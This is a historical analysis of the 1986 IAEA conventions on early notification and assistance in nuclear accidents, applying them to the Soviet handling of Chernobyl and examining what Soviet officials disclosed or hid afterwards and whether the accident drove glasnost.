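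On 21 May the Board of Governors decided that government experts should draft two agreements, one on early notification and one on assistance. Australia had been pressing for both since early May. The Board also called a separate meeting at which Soviet specialists would explain the accident. That meeting began on 25 August, ten days after the drafters had finished, so its findings about the reactor did not influence the treaties.

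Drafters from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July. Ambassador van Gorkom, a Dutch diplomat, chaired the meeting, and the agency's staff supplied drafts to work from. IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the texts they agreed on 15 August, several proposals they rejected, and a summary of the speeches on the last day. In one of those speeches, the American expert said that his government had made a proposal in 1981, and that other countries had not been ready for such treaties until the previous few months.

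The agency's General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, adopted both treaties at a special session on 26 September and opened them for signature the same day. Each treaty would take effect 30 days after three states had accepted it. The Notification Convention came into force on 27 October 1986 and the Assistance Convention on 26 February 1987. Argentina's expert worried that three states were too few. He also objected that signing would bind a state at once unless the state explicitly made ratification a condition.

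### Why the clause on weapons is voluntary

Most of the delegations that spoke on the last day would have preferred a duty to report any accident that could send dangerous radioactivity abroad, including one with a nuclear weapon. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed a text that covered all such accidents without mentioning weapons. Iran also proposed a version that named weapons and weapon tests.

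Until the day before the talks ended, the United States' expert had instructions to oppose any inclusion of weapons activities, "whether implicit or explicit". He cited national security. He also argued that, compared with reactors and the plants that make and reprocess their fuel, weapons accidents and radiation from tests were too small a hazard to justify detailed obligations.

India's expert answered both. If the safety precautions for weapons were as foolproof as their owners claimed, these governments would have practically nothing to report and could safely accept the duty. They were also being asked only for an immediate warning, not for secrets. This is convincing for the warning but less so for the technical data that must follow under the convention, since foreign scientists could learn something about a damaged weapon's design from the composition of its radioactive material.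 But the drafters could have dealt with that by requiring only a warning for accidents involving weapons.

France's support for full coverage committed it to less than it seemed to, because its expert declared that a state had an implicit right to withhold information that might endanger its national security. Australia's expert said that three of the five nuclear-weapon states had favoured the widest coverage from the start, and Iran's expert blamed two countries for blocking it. Neither expert named the two. One was clearly the United States, and the other may have been Britain, whose expert called the eventual compromise "fully in line" with her government's position.

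The compromise came on the last day. Several experts, including Iran's, asked the chairman to try once more, and after consultations he proposed adding one sentence, which became article 3. Under this article, states "may notify" others of accidents that the rest of the convention does not cover. The US government authorised its expert to accept. He and his British and Chinese colleagues then said that their governments would report weapons accidents that affected other countries anyway. The Soviet expert said that the new article created "favourable conditions" for doing so and that his government was prepared to proceed along those lines.

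The clause is voluntary because at least one major nuclear power would not accept a duty, and the other governments preferred a treaty that included that power. India's expert said the convention had "congenital defects" but did not block it. Sweden's expert accepted the omission "with the greatest reluctance". Japan's expert hoped that states would treat article 3 as a genuine legal obligation, although its wording is "may". The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986) for the September session took note of declarations by "several States" that they were ready to report other accidents. Governments could drop these political promises without leaving the treaty.

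The duty to report applies to any reactor "wherever located". In a legal analysis of the two treaties, reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, B. Moser concludes that this covers both civil and military reactors, whether fixed or mobile. A government must therefore report a serious accident to a submarine's reactor, but not one to the warheads on board. Switzerland's expert thought this was the first multilateral treaty to cover military nuclear facilities.

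### The Notification Convention, article by article

The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) runs to seven pages. Article 1 lists the facilities and activities that count:

- nuclear reactors
- plants that make, process or reprocess nuclear fuel
- plants that handle radioactive waste
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuel and waste
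- the making, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioactive materials for farming, industry, medicine and research
- the use of such materials to power spacecraft

An accident at one of these creates a duty only if it has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or could cross an international border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Moser points out that the release itself must be actual or probable, while the crossing need only be possible. The convention does not define "radiological safety significance", and the government with the accident has to judge it first.

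Article 2 sets out the duty in two steps. The government must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected what kind of accident has happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. Canada's expert wanted it understood that "where appropriate" qualified only "exact", so that nobody could leave out the location altogether. The government must then "promptly" send the data listed in article 5:

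1. the time, place and nature of the accident
2. the facility or activity involved
3. the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
4. the character of the release, including, as far as practicable, what is in it, how much there is and how high it has risen
5. the weather and water conditions that will carry it
6. the results of radiation monitoring
7. the measures taken or planned to protect people outside the site
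8. how the release will probably behave over time

It owes only what it has at the time, but must add to this as the emergency develops.

The government may contact other states directly or through the IAEA. Under article 4 the agency passes the first warning on to all its members, all parties to the convention and any other state that may be affected. It provides later data on request to members, parties and international organisations. Argentina's expert noticed that the convention does not require the agency to send these data to an affected country that is neither a member nor a party. Under article 7 each party must name a contact point that can send and receive warnings at any hour.

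Recipients may use the data freely unless the sender has provided them in confidence. According to Argentina's expert, the paragraph containing this rule was originally meant to ensure that governments used the data to protect health and not for political or commercial ends. Under the final version, a government could send its neighbours a full account of the radiation coming their way and forbid them to publish it. It could not keep the accident itself secret in this way, because the exception does not cover the first warning under article 2.

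If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must first try to settle it between themselves. After a year, either may take the dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court in The Hague. But any state can opt out of both when it joins. Indonesia's expert announced that his government would opt out of the court if it joined, and France's expert reserved the right to declare an opt-out. The drafters decided against a general article on reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. Egypt's expert warned that the ordinary legal rule would then apply, allowing only reservations compatible with a treaty's purpose, and that the parties would have to agree on what the purpose was. A party can leave the convention with one year's notice.

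### Asking for help and paying for it

The Assistance Convention draws more on the 1984 guidelines than on anything that happened at Chernobyl. Under its text (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986), a state that needs help may ask any other party, the IAEA or another international organisation, wherever the accident began, but must specify what it needs. The state it asks must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but may refuse. No state has to ask for help or accept an offer, so Moscow could have turned down the Western governments that offered assistance in April 1986 without breaking these rules.

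The state that requests help directs the work on its own territory. The assisting government names someone to take charge of its people and equipment and work with the local authorities. Both governments must protect confidential information, and the assisting government must make "every effort" to coordinate with the host before telling the public anything about the assistance. These terms make foreign help less risky for a secretive state, because they give it some say over what the helpers announce.

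Under the guidelines, the state that asked for help should pay for it unless the two states agreed otherwise. The convention instead lets the assisting state decide whether to charge, and that state should consider, among other things, the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. Moser calls free help the basic principle of the convention's article on costs. That seems overstated, because an assisting state "may" offer free help but has no duty to. The American expert said his government would offer help on condition of repayment and then consider waiving it.

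Helpers also receive generous legal protection. The host may not arrest, prosecute or tax them for what they do in the course of their duties. Except in cases of wilful misconduct, it gives up its own claims against them, deals with claims by anyone else, and compensates the helpers' side for deaths, injuries and lost equipment. When a state joins, it may opt out of these provisions entirely, or opt out of the liability rules only for cases where the helpers were grossly negligent.

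Argentina's expert compared the result to a commercial service contract. A country in the middle of a disaster would be responsible for damage done by its rescuers as well as for the disaster itself. Luxembourg's expert objected that a neighbour whose reactor had contaminated Luxembourg could send a team to help and then charge for it. He thought his government very unlikely to sign. Sweden's expert argued in favour of having such rules, because when hours count, it helps if governments have already agreed how people and equipment will cross the border.

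Luxembourg's objection is the strongest of these. The drafters responded by leaving the liability of the country that caused the accident to other treaties and national law, and in 1986 neither offered much to foreign victims of a Soviet reactor accident. Argentina's complaint is weaker, because fewer governments would send people without legal protection. The American expert said his government could more easily offer help to countries that accepted these articles in full.

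The Assistance Convention covers "radiological emergencies" as well as nuclear accidents but does not define the term. Egypt's expert understood the convention to be wider in scope than the Notification Convention. Moser thought that the term, taken literally, could include damage from weapons or weapon tests, although the IAEA is supposed to deal only with peaceful uses. Moser recommended an amendment to settle the point.

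### What Moscow would have owed in April 1986

Unit 4 exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April. If the Notification Convention had been in force then for the Soviet Union and its European neighbours, two of its conditions would have been met within seconds, because a reactor had released radioactive material. The first notice has to state only what happened, when and where. The plant director's first report gave Moscow most of this within hours.

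On that first day Moscow could have used the reassuring reports from the plant and the Energy Ministry to argue that it had no duty to report the accident. A fire at a power station creates no such duty if it neither releases radioactive material nor threatens to. Gennady Shasharin, a senior energy official, believed for most of the day that water was cooling the core effectively, according to the Kyiv Post. Nothing had yet crossed an international border either, because the wind, according to Zerkalo, was at first blowing the smoke north-northwest towards Belarus, which was part of the Soviet Union.

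This argument weakens as the day goes on. A release need only be capable of crossing a border, and the release from an uncontrolled fire at a large reactor surely was. The KGB also had its readings from Pripyat, which may already have been alarming. Because the convention binds the state as a whole, a government could hardly claim as an excuse that the KGB knew about the radiation and the prime minister did not. Still, an official who had seen only the reports from the plant and the ministry could have concluded in good faith that no notice was due.

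If the early notification convention had been in force, article 1 would, on any reasonable reading, have required the Soviet government to report the accident in the early hours of 27 April, when it learned that the reactor was damaged. It would have had to warn the IAEA and every country the cloud might reach, when the cloud was only beginning to arrive over Sweden.

On Monday 28 April, Swedish diplomats asked one Soviet agency after another for an explanation. Article 7 would have given them one number to call, with somebody on duty to answer it. Article 6 might not have helped them, because it obliges a state to answer further questions from an affected country only if that state is already providing information under article 2. A government that had sent nothing could say that article 6 did not yet apply, but this would draw attention to its breach of article 2.

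The announcement at nine that evening came about forty hours after the Soviet government had lost its last plausible excuse for silence. Even if it had come earlier, it would not have met the convention's duty to notify, because TASS issued it to the public and the convention requires notice to governments or the IAEA. The table compares the announcement's contents with the data required by article 5.

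| Data due under article 5 | What Soviet officials had by 28 April | What the announcement included |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature | All three | The place, and damage to a reactor |
| Facility | Unit 4 | The plant, but not which reactor |
| Cause and likely development | A turbine test was under way; cause not established | Nothing |
| Character of the release | Some radiation readings, not all of them reliable | Nothing |
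| Weather | Ordinary forecasts | Nothing |
| Monitoring results | The cloud had reached Vilnius on 27 April | Nothing |
| Protective measures | The evacuation of Pripyat | "Measures", without mentioning the evacuation |
| How the release would behave | Only that it was continuing | Nothing |

The duty to send updates would have mattered as much over the following week. On the evening of 29 April the government said that radiation levels had stabilised. In August, Soviet experts told the IAEA that they estimated the reactor was releasing about two million curies (a unit of radioactivity) a day five days after the accident began. The rate then rose again, to about eight million on the ninth day, partly because material dropped on the core by helicopters was trapping heat. These figures could be wrong by half in either direction. Moscow might also have replied that it owed only the data it had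 at the time, and its specialists may have worked out the totals much later. But it knew about the evacuation and the readings from Vilnius at the time, so it could not have used that defence for them.

Even full compliance with the convention would have left much hidden. Moscow could have sent all of the later data in confidence, and it would not have had to tell the people of Kiev anything, because the convention covers only what governments tell each other.

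### A vague threshold, no deadline and no inspectors

Some of the drafters' own colleagues were the first to criticize the threshold for reporting an accident. Luxembourg had no reactors but had a very large nuclear plant just across its border, and its expert regretted that the threshold was not more precise. The Canadian and Portuguese experts wanted the Board to define it or find better wording. The Dutch expert objected that the country that had the accident would decide both whether a release was significant for safety and whether it was likely to affect anyone else. The Swiss expert added that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, so they could hardly agree on what was "significant".

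Switzerland, Austria and Italy had proposed that a government should also have to notify others whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own population. It is much harder to dispute whether people have been evacuated than whether radiation is significant. The Swiss expert thought this would also benefit the country with the accident, because early and reliable information would counter false press reports and so protect its trade and tourism. This was a reasonable point after the stories of thousands of dead at Chernobyl. Other experts objected that the Board had asked only for a treaty about accidents with possible effects abroad. Italy still refused to join the consensus on the convention's scope, at least until the September session.

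The main reply to the critics was that governments should interpret the wording broadly. The Dutch expert accepted the text on the understanding that an accident serious enough to require extensive protective measures at home would automatically be covered. The Australian expert said that governments should notify in case of doubt, and that "accident" included sabotage and terrorist attacks. These statements are on record and could help a court interpret the convention. But they are only the views of some delegations, and the majority had not adopted much the same rule when it was proposed in writing.

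This matters little for a disaster like Chernobyl, which plainly met the threshold within a day, but it matters for smaller accidents. Had the convention applied in 1975, when a fuel channel burst at Leningrad and reportedly sent contamination as far as Scandinavia, Moscow could have called the amounts insignificant, and a neighbour with a few raised readings would have found it difficult to prove otherwise. Sweden's expert hoped that pairs or groups of countries would agree on exact trigger levels, but his American colleague considered the convention "fully adequate in itself". Iran proposed that such agreements include advance emergency planning, which the 1985 guidelines had recommended at length, but gave way when the United States opposed it.

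The lack of a deadline is easier to defend, because "forthwith" is stricter than a number of hours. A government with 24 hours to report might use all of them, and in April 1986 such a limit would have let the Soviet government lawfully stay silent for the whole first day. The bigger problem is that the convention does not make clear when the duty to report begins. It could be when the accident happens, when someone at the plant understands it, or when the news reaches an official with the authority to tell other countries. Where subordinates are afraid to report bad news, these moments can be a day apart. A duty that began at the first alarm outside the plant would have been easier to check.

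Verification is the most serious of the three criticisms. The IAEA can forward a warning, but the convention gives it no power to demand one, visit the site or announce an accident that a government has not reported. Article 8 provides for one kind of independent evidence, by letting a country without nuclear activities ask the agency to look into a radiation monitoring system for it if a neighbouring nuclear country has not joined. A more useful article, dropped during the negotiations, would have required countries that detected contamination to send their measurements to the agency, which would have passed them on to others in the path of the cloud. Argentina's expert, who called the article vital, said the drafters left it out because of a legal argument about receiving overlapping information from two sources. Overlapping information had exposed the accident in April, when Swedish, Finnish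 and Danish readings agreed with one another.

Defenders of the convention can reply that radiation detectors in other countries partly take the place of inspections. A government gains little by delaying a warning if it knows that a release large enough to endanger another country will usually be detected there. The courts add almost nothing to this pressure, since a dispute cannot reach them for a year and many governments may have opted out. Detection depends on the neighbours having good instruments, as Sweden did in 1986, and on the radioactivity crossing a border. If it doesn't cross one, the government has no duty to warn other states.

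## How much did the Soviet Union reveal afterwards?

By August 1986 the Soviet government was telling foreign nuclear experts far more about Chernobyl than it had told anyone in the spring. It told its own citizens much less. It concealed a fault in the reactor's control rods from both groups, although the Politburo had heard about it in July.

### The Politburo session of 3 July

The government commission under Boris Shcherbina took about two months to investigate. The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) contains a partial record of the session at which he presented its findings. Shcherbina ranked the staff's "very crude violation" of the rules as the first cause and flaws in the reactor's design as the second. He said the flaws had turned the staff's mistakes into the biggest accident in the industry's history.

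He said that steam in the core sped up the chain reaction about twice as much as the designers had predicted, and that the control rods could strengthen the reaction when they first entered the core. The reactor also had no system to shut it down automatically if its power fell too low. The commission's experts had concluded that the design was incompatible with modern safety requirements and that the reactor would be "ostracized" after an international inspection. Shcherbina wanted the country to finish the six units of this type that it was building and then build no more.

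The officials responsible for the design defended it. Meshkov, the first deputy minister at the weapons ministry, insisted that the reactor was safe if people followed the rules. Gorbachev replied that Meshkov had been asserting the same thing for thirty years. Valery Legasov, a senior scientist at the Kurchatov Institute, which was the reactor's scientific adviser, told the meeting that the RBMK fell short of both Soviet and international requirements and that he was partly to blame. Gorbachev had reason to agree that Legasov shared the blame. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986) records Gorbachev recalling a newspaper article, signed by Legasov, that held up nuclear energy as a benchmark of safety.

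On 19 July the Politburo issued a public statement that attributed the accident to badly prepared and poorly supervised experiments on a turbine generator, as Smale (1986) reported for the Associated Press. The statement revealed more than Gorbachev's television speech, which had left out the test. The secret report also blamed the staff first, so the leaders did not invent the operators' guilt for the public. But they did not publish their own commission's conclusions about the reactor.

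### The Vienna meeting

More than 500 experts from 62 countries came to the IAEA's review meeting in Vienna on 25–29 August. Legasov led a delegation of 28. In *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, a report for Britain's atomic energy authority, Gittus (1986) noted that the audience filled two rooms, with people in one watching on closed-circuit television. Legasov introduced the Soviet engineers and doctors by explaining what each had done after the accident. According to the popular history website All That's Interesting, he spoke for five hours and answered questions for another hour.

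The delegation also handed out a long technical report in two parts, and the other participants responded with hundreds of written questions. The Soviet experts reconstructed the accident almost second by second, estimated how much radioactivity had escaped each day, and described the treatment of the injured. They also gave radiation doses for the population, which foreigners could use to estimate future deaths. The IAEA's safety advisers calculated that radiation would cause about 170 extra cancer deaths among the 135,000 evacuees over 70 years, compared with 27,000 cancer deaths from other causes. For the 75 million people in the European part of the Soviet Union, they gave only a percentage increase in cancer deaths, of 0.03 to 0.15 per cent. If a fifth of those people would have died of cancer anyway, as the advisers assumed for the evacuees, that comes to between 4,500 and 22,500 extra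 deaths.

Western experts were impressed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain* called the Soviet account "revealing and frank", and it included some unexpected admissions. Legasov said that just after the accident Moscow had heard that the operators had the reactor under control, when in fact it had been destroyed. He listed weaknesses of the design and faulted the designers of the control system for not guarding against such a chain of errors. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) also called the report "very frank". The IAEA's advisers wrote that the meeting had exceeded expectations, which were probably low because the Soviet announcement in April had been only four sentences long.

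The Soviet explanation also suited many of the people who praised it. Nuclear Engineering International later pointed out that Western nuclear officials had to persuade anxious publics that nothing similar could happen at home. Endorsing an account centred on human error in a peculiarly Soviet reactor helped them do that. *Western experts rule out N-accident* quotes Pierre Tanguy, the head of nuclear safety at the French electricity company EDF, as saying that the lessons were "specific to the Chernobyl reactor type", though they added to general knowledge. Some delegates were less comfortable, and TIME's *Soviet Union We Are Still Not Satisfied* reported "doubts and mistrust" beneath the cordial surface.

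### What the delegation left out

The Soviet data included the positions of the control rods and the distribution of power in the core just before the accident. When foreign analysts put these figures into their computer models, some could not reproduce the surge that the delegation had described. Steam did not seem to be enough, so they looked for something else that could have added to the reaction and identified the graphite beneath the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the graphite's effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987, according to the IAEA's 1992 review.

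This is both the best argument for calling the 1986 meeting real transparency and the best evidence that the delegation was not fully open. The delegation released enough data for outsiders to test its account and find a gap in it. But Legasov had been present on 3 July when Shcherbina described the problem with the rods. In Vienna, the delegation announced that operators would no longer be able to withdraw rods completely. That change largely fixes the problem, but the delegation did not tell its audience about the flaw. According to the Kyiv Post, Legasov said afterwards that he had not lied in Vienna but had not told the whole truth. In a recorded conversation translated as *Tape 5 Side A* (2020), he said more bluntly that a protection system must act faster than the power can build up, and that the RBMK's was five to six times too slow.

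Another Soviet statement in Vienna is hard to reconcile with the Politburo record. The experts said that 100 reactor-years of RBMK operation had produced no accident that could count as a "precursor" of Chernobyl. Yet Shcherbina had told the Politburo that a fuel channel in Chernobyl's first unit was destroyed in 1982. At the same session the plant's former director, Viktor Bryukhanov, called the 1982 accident "the exact same situation" and mentioned the 1975 accident at Leningrad. The IAEA's advisers suspected that the Soviet side was using "precursor" in an unusual sense.

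In the week after the meeting, the experts also said orally that safety rules forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat, which would have made the test at 200 megawatts a clear violation. No such rule existed at the time of the accident. Shcherbina had told the Politburo that a rule requiring a shutdown at 700 megawatts was "now" in place, so the experts seem to have presented a rule made after the accident as one the operators had broken. This may have been a misunderstanding.

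The written report had gaps too. Alexander Sich, an American nuclear engineer who spent 18 months at Chernobyl in the early 1990s, repeats in the Kyiv Post an account that the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson gave at a Moscow conference in 1991. According to this account, Legasov had about six pages on fallout over Belarus removed just before the meeting, and the Central Committee cut pages about heavy contamination in the Bryansk region of Russia. The account is second-hand, but if it is right, the cuts hid from foreigners the same facts that the government was hiding from the people living in those areas.

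Sich's other main charge concerns the 5,000 tonnes of sand, lead, clay and other material that helicopters dropped on the burning reactor. Legasov presented the operation as a success, but Sich found that the material had missed the core and lay in a mound in the hall above. If he is right, it could not have smothered the fire. Nor could it have trapped heat and so caused the second rise in the release, as the Soviet experts believed it had. But nobody had properly examined the inside of the ruin by August 1986, so the Soviet account looks more like a mistake than a deception.

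The delegation was hardly neutral. *Information on the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station* lists the organisations that supplied its material, including the Kurchatov Institute and the institute that designed the reactor. Shcherbina's commission had held both institutes partly responsible for the accident.

### How the explanation changed between 1986 and 1992

The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, or INSAG, wrote its summary of the meeting in a week. The IAEA describes this report, INSAG-1, as an "agreed report" prepared jointly with the Soviet experts. The group found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to develop others, but warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct. It concluded that the root cause was the "human element". The group published a revision, INSAG-7, in 1992.

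| Point | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in power to 30 megawatts before the test | Operator's error | Cause unknown |
| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | Not forbidden, but should have been |
| Switching off the emergency cooling system | Violation | Allowed, with the chief engineer's approval; did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Violation; this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Required at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
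| Too few control rods in the core | Violation | Violation, but the operators did not know why it was so dangerous |
| Graphite beneath the control rods | Not mentioned | Probably decisive |
| Main emphasis | Operators | Design, poor regulation and a weak safety culture, as well as operators |

The change came partly from better computer models but mostly from two new Soviet reports, which INSAG-7 reprints. Nikolai Shteynberg, an engineer who had worked at Chernobyl for years, chaired the more critical inquiry for the state nuclear safety committee. In 1991 his inquiry concluded that the reactor did not meet Soviet safety rules already in force when it was designed, and it cleared the operators of several charges. By then Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, had served about three years of a ten-year sentence.

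INSAG-7 still faulted the operators. It declined to retract the first report, and some of its harshest criticism was of the decision to change the test on the spot. Dyatlov thought it did not go far enough in correcting the earlier account. In Nuclear Engineering International, he complained that it repeated an error about the temperature of the cooling water that he had pointed out to the head of the IAEA in 1987.

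Sich accuses the IAEA of endorsing a false story because it had to promote nuclear power as well as oversee its safety. The IAEA did have a conflict of interest, and a report agreed on with the country under investigation could not be independent. But INSAG seems to have been too trusting in 1986 rather than complicit. It had no right to demand documents from Moscow, and once it had the new Soviet findings it printed them in full, even though they undermined its own first report.

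### What citizens were not told

On 22 August 1986, three days before the Vienna meeting opened, the Politburo's group on the accident considered what to do with contaminated meat. About 10,000 tonnes were already in cold storage, and officials expected another 30,000 by the end of the year. They recommended spreading it as widely as possible around the country and mixing one part with ten parts of clean meat in sausages and tinned food. This would have kept each person's dose low, but buyers could not know which products contained the meat or choose to avoid them.

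The group's papers, which Savranskaya published with an essay by the journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, contain other decisions of this kind. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted radiation dose for the population to ten times the old limit, and to fifty times in special cases. In June officials proposed letting children and pregnant women return to 237 settlements where they would receive up to 10 rem in the first year, twice the legal annual limit for an American nuclear worker. Governments raise limits in emergencies because moving people also does harm, but these families could not weigh the risk themselves.

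Doctors and local scientists faced similar restrictions. According to Sich's account of a talk by Wilson, the health authorities forbade doctors in Ukraine and Belarus to mention radiation in their diagnoses, and the KGB confiscated radiation meters from doctors and private citizens. In May 1986 officials in Belarus suppressed appeals to stop children drinking milk. Clean-up workers' health records disappeared after their service. Publishing unauthorised radiation measurements was still forbidden in 1990.

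The state did take some steps to look after people's health. In a document that Savranskaya summarises, the Ukrainian health minister reported that doctors had examined children's thyroids at least two or three times in 1986. The results went to the health ministry in Moscow but not to the public. In October 1986 a group of sick clean-up workers wrote to *Pravda*, the party newspaper, about poor treatment and a lack of warm clothes. The editor passed their letter to the party leadership, which condemned an "unacceptably heartless" attitude and ordered officials to deal with the complaints.

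The weather service had mapped radiation levels across Ukraine, Belarus and western Russia by July 1987, but Soviet newspapers did not print detailed contamination maps until early 1989. In the meantime, the 1987 ban on naming the worst-affected towns kept residents from looking up whether their town was one of them. Ukrinform's *Chornobyl* likewise says open discussion of the accident's causes and consequences began nearly three years after it happened.

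Legasov took his own life in April 1988, almost exactly two years after the explosion. Nuclear Engineering International's *Legasov suicide leaves unanswered questions* reports that the first official notice gave no cause of death, but that within a month *Pravda* was printing extracts from the memoirs he had dictated. Officials still controlled what could be published. That November, Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev that they were holding up *The Chernobyl Notebook* by Grigori Medvedev, a former deputy chief engineer at the plant whom the energy ministry had sent back to investigate. Sakharov also objected that the public had no say in nuclear policy. He threatened to make Medvedev's book widely known abroad. The Moscow literary journal *Novy Mir* published it in 1989.

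### The secret protocols and the health figures

Yaroshinskaya came from Zhytomyr, 86 miles from Chernobyl, and had been trying to document the cover-up since 1986. She was a member of the Soviet parliament, whose deputies finally received the protocols of the Politburo's group after the failed coup of August 1991 led to a ban on the Communist Party. In December she saw workers loading the deputies' archives into cars. The parliament's copying office refused to copy the protocols, and an official told her to get permission from the organisation that had classified them, which was the now-banned party. She copied them at the newspaper *Izvestia* instead, put the originals back in her safe, and then swapped the first protocol for its copy and kept the original. The most damaging Soviet documents about Chernobyl therefore came out without a government decision to release them, because the state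 was collapsing and Yaroshinskaya acted quickly.

The protocols are strong evidence of what officials decided, but weaker evidence for Yaroshinskaya's medical conclusions. The number of people in hospital reached 10,198 on 12 May 1986, then fell as a general discharge began. She argues that this "miraculous" recovery happened because officials raised the dose limits and patients no longer counted as ill.

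The dates do not fit this well. The ministry raised the limits on 8 May, and the total was still high four days later. Doctors also diagnose radiation sickness from symptoms and blood counts, not from permitted doses. Only 345 of the 10,198 had such symptoms, and the protocol describes the whole group as under "examination and treatment", so most may have been in hospital for checks. The Soviet experts told the Vienna meeting that 203 people, all plant staff and firemen, had radiation sickness, and that none of the evacuees had needed hospital treatment for radiation injuries. That denial is also somewhat suspect, given what doctors were allowed to write down. The protocols alone do not show how many of the others were ill.

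Some of her other claims need correcting. She writes that a dose of 100 rem "guarantees cancer". The risk figure that INSAG used in 1986 implies about one extra cancer death for every hundred people who receive that dose over the whole body. Later estimates of the risk are several times higher but still far below certainty. She also quotes a Soviet prosecutor's figure for the meat produced above the contamination limit between 1986 and 1989. The figure is 47,500 tonnes in the essay that Savranskaya published but 47.5 tonnes in Yaroshinskaya (2011), *Chernobyl's Dirty Secrets*. The larger number must be nearer the truth, because 10,000 tonnes were in cold storage by August 1986.

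### The *Admiral Nakhimov* and K-219

Two days after the Vienna meeting ended, the Soviet liner *Admiral Nakhimov* collided with a freighter in the Black Sea near Novorossiysk. It sank within minutes, and 423 of the more than 1,200 people on board died. Within about two days the government had announced the sinking and given figures for the dead and missing. The first announcement about Chernobyl had taken longer and contained no figures. No foreign government had forced the news out this time, so the announcement is some evidence that the Soviet government had become more open. But the sinking involved no secret technology, and officials could not have hidden it for long because hundreds of survivors were ashore and families were waiting for news.

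On 3 October an explosion in a missile tube crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic, several hundred miles from Bermuda. The next day Moscow informed Washington and announced the accident publicly, saying there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or radioactive contamination. The submarine sank on 6 October. The Soviet Union had signed the Notification Convention a week before the explosion, but the treaty was not yet in force and, even if it had been, reporting on the warheads would have been voluntary. Moscow disclosed this accident much faster than it had disclosed Chernobyl in April, even though it involved weapons, the most secret subject of all. But openness was easy in this case, because American forces were watching the submarine on the surface and Gorbachev was due to meet Reagan in Reykjavik a week after the announcement.

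## Did Chernobyl push Gorbachev toward glasnost?

The Soviet government announced the *Admiral Nakhimov* and K-219 accidents faster than it had announced Chernobyl, which suggests that Gorbachev had learned from Chernobyl. But he had been promising openness since before he took office, so the faster announcements may have been part of a policy already under way.

In an essay for the accident's twentieth anniversary, Gorbachev (2006) called Chernobyl perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse, "even more than my launch of perestroika", his programme of economic and political restructuring. Goble (2001) wrote in *Explosive end to denial* that the accident forced the leadership to open the way for glasnost. In RFE/RL's *Chornobyl 20 Years After* (2006), the journalist Masha Lipman and the Belarusian writer Svetlana Alexievich both call the accident a turning point.

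Other historians argue that glasnost came before the accident. Himka (2024) points out that the Communist Party formally endorsed glasnost at its congress in February 1986, two months before the explosion. On this view, the accident could have tested the policy or sped it up, but not started it. Zubok, in *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*, describes Gorbachev using the crisis to turn against the old nuclear elite. In the University of Alberta's *Chernobyl's legacy led to fall of Soviet Union, improved safety* (2020), David Marples, who was studying Soviet nuclear power before the accident, says it catalysed later protest movements. Harvard historian Serhii Plokhy links the disaster to Ukraine's independence in his 2018 history of Chernobyl.

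These views conflict less than they seem to. Chernobyl might have had little effect on Gorbachev's thinking and still have helped to break up the Soviet Union.

### Gorbachev as a witness

In his essay, Gorbachev writes that the accident did more than anything else to make free expression possible, but even he does not say that it began glasnost. He writes that glasnost was "already established" by then and that the accident showed how important it was to continue it. His exact wording is weak evidence because versions of the essay differ. The one that Project Syndicate published as *Turning Point at Chernobyl* (2006) has "main cause" where another has "real cause".

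Several of the essay's other statements are wrong. Gorbachev writes that the Politburo met on the morning of the explosion, but the full Politburo first discussed it two days later. He dates *Pravda*'s first report to 28 April, although the government announced nothing until nine that evening. He says that the leaders had nothing to hide and had no information for a day and a half, but Moscow kept quiet for most of two days after it learned that the reactor was damaged.

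Gorbachev also had a personal reason to emphasize Chernobyl, since many Russians blame his reforms for the end of the Soviet Union. In the same essay, he rejects the idea that the cost of Chernobyl stopped the arms race, because he had proposed disarmament in January 1986, before the accident. The same argument from dates counts against his claim about free expression.

The Politburo's papers from 1986 are better evidence because the speakers did not know how events would turn out. They show Gorbachev pressing for a quick statement on 28 April. On 3 July the members and their invited experts argued openly about who was to blame, and Savranskaya sees the influence of glasnost in how much they disagreed. But these are partial records of a few meetings, and the members could argue frankly in private without telling the public.

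Foreign intelligence heard contradictory rumours. The CIA's research paper *The Chernobyl' Accident: Social and Political Implications* (1987), which the agency released in 2025, repeats one report that Gorbachev wanted to publish the news early but that everyone in the Politburo except the KGB chief and Vorotnikov resisted. It repeats another that the Ukrainian party leader, Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, contacted Gorbachev within an hour of the explosion and that Gorbachev told him to say nothing. The analysts suspected that Gorbachev's supporters had spread stories of a divided leadership to protect him. The record of 28 April shows the Politburo hesitating over timing and wording and then agreeing to announce the accident, with no sign that Gorbachev was outvoted.

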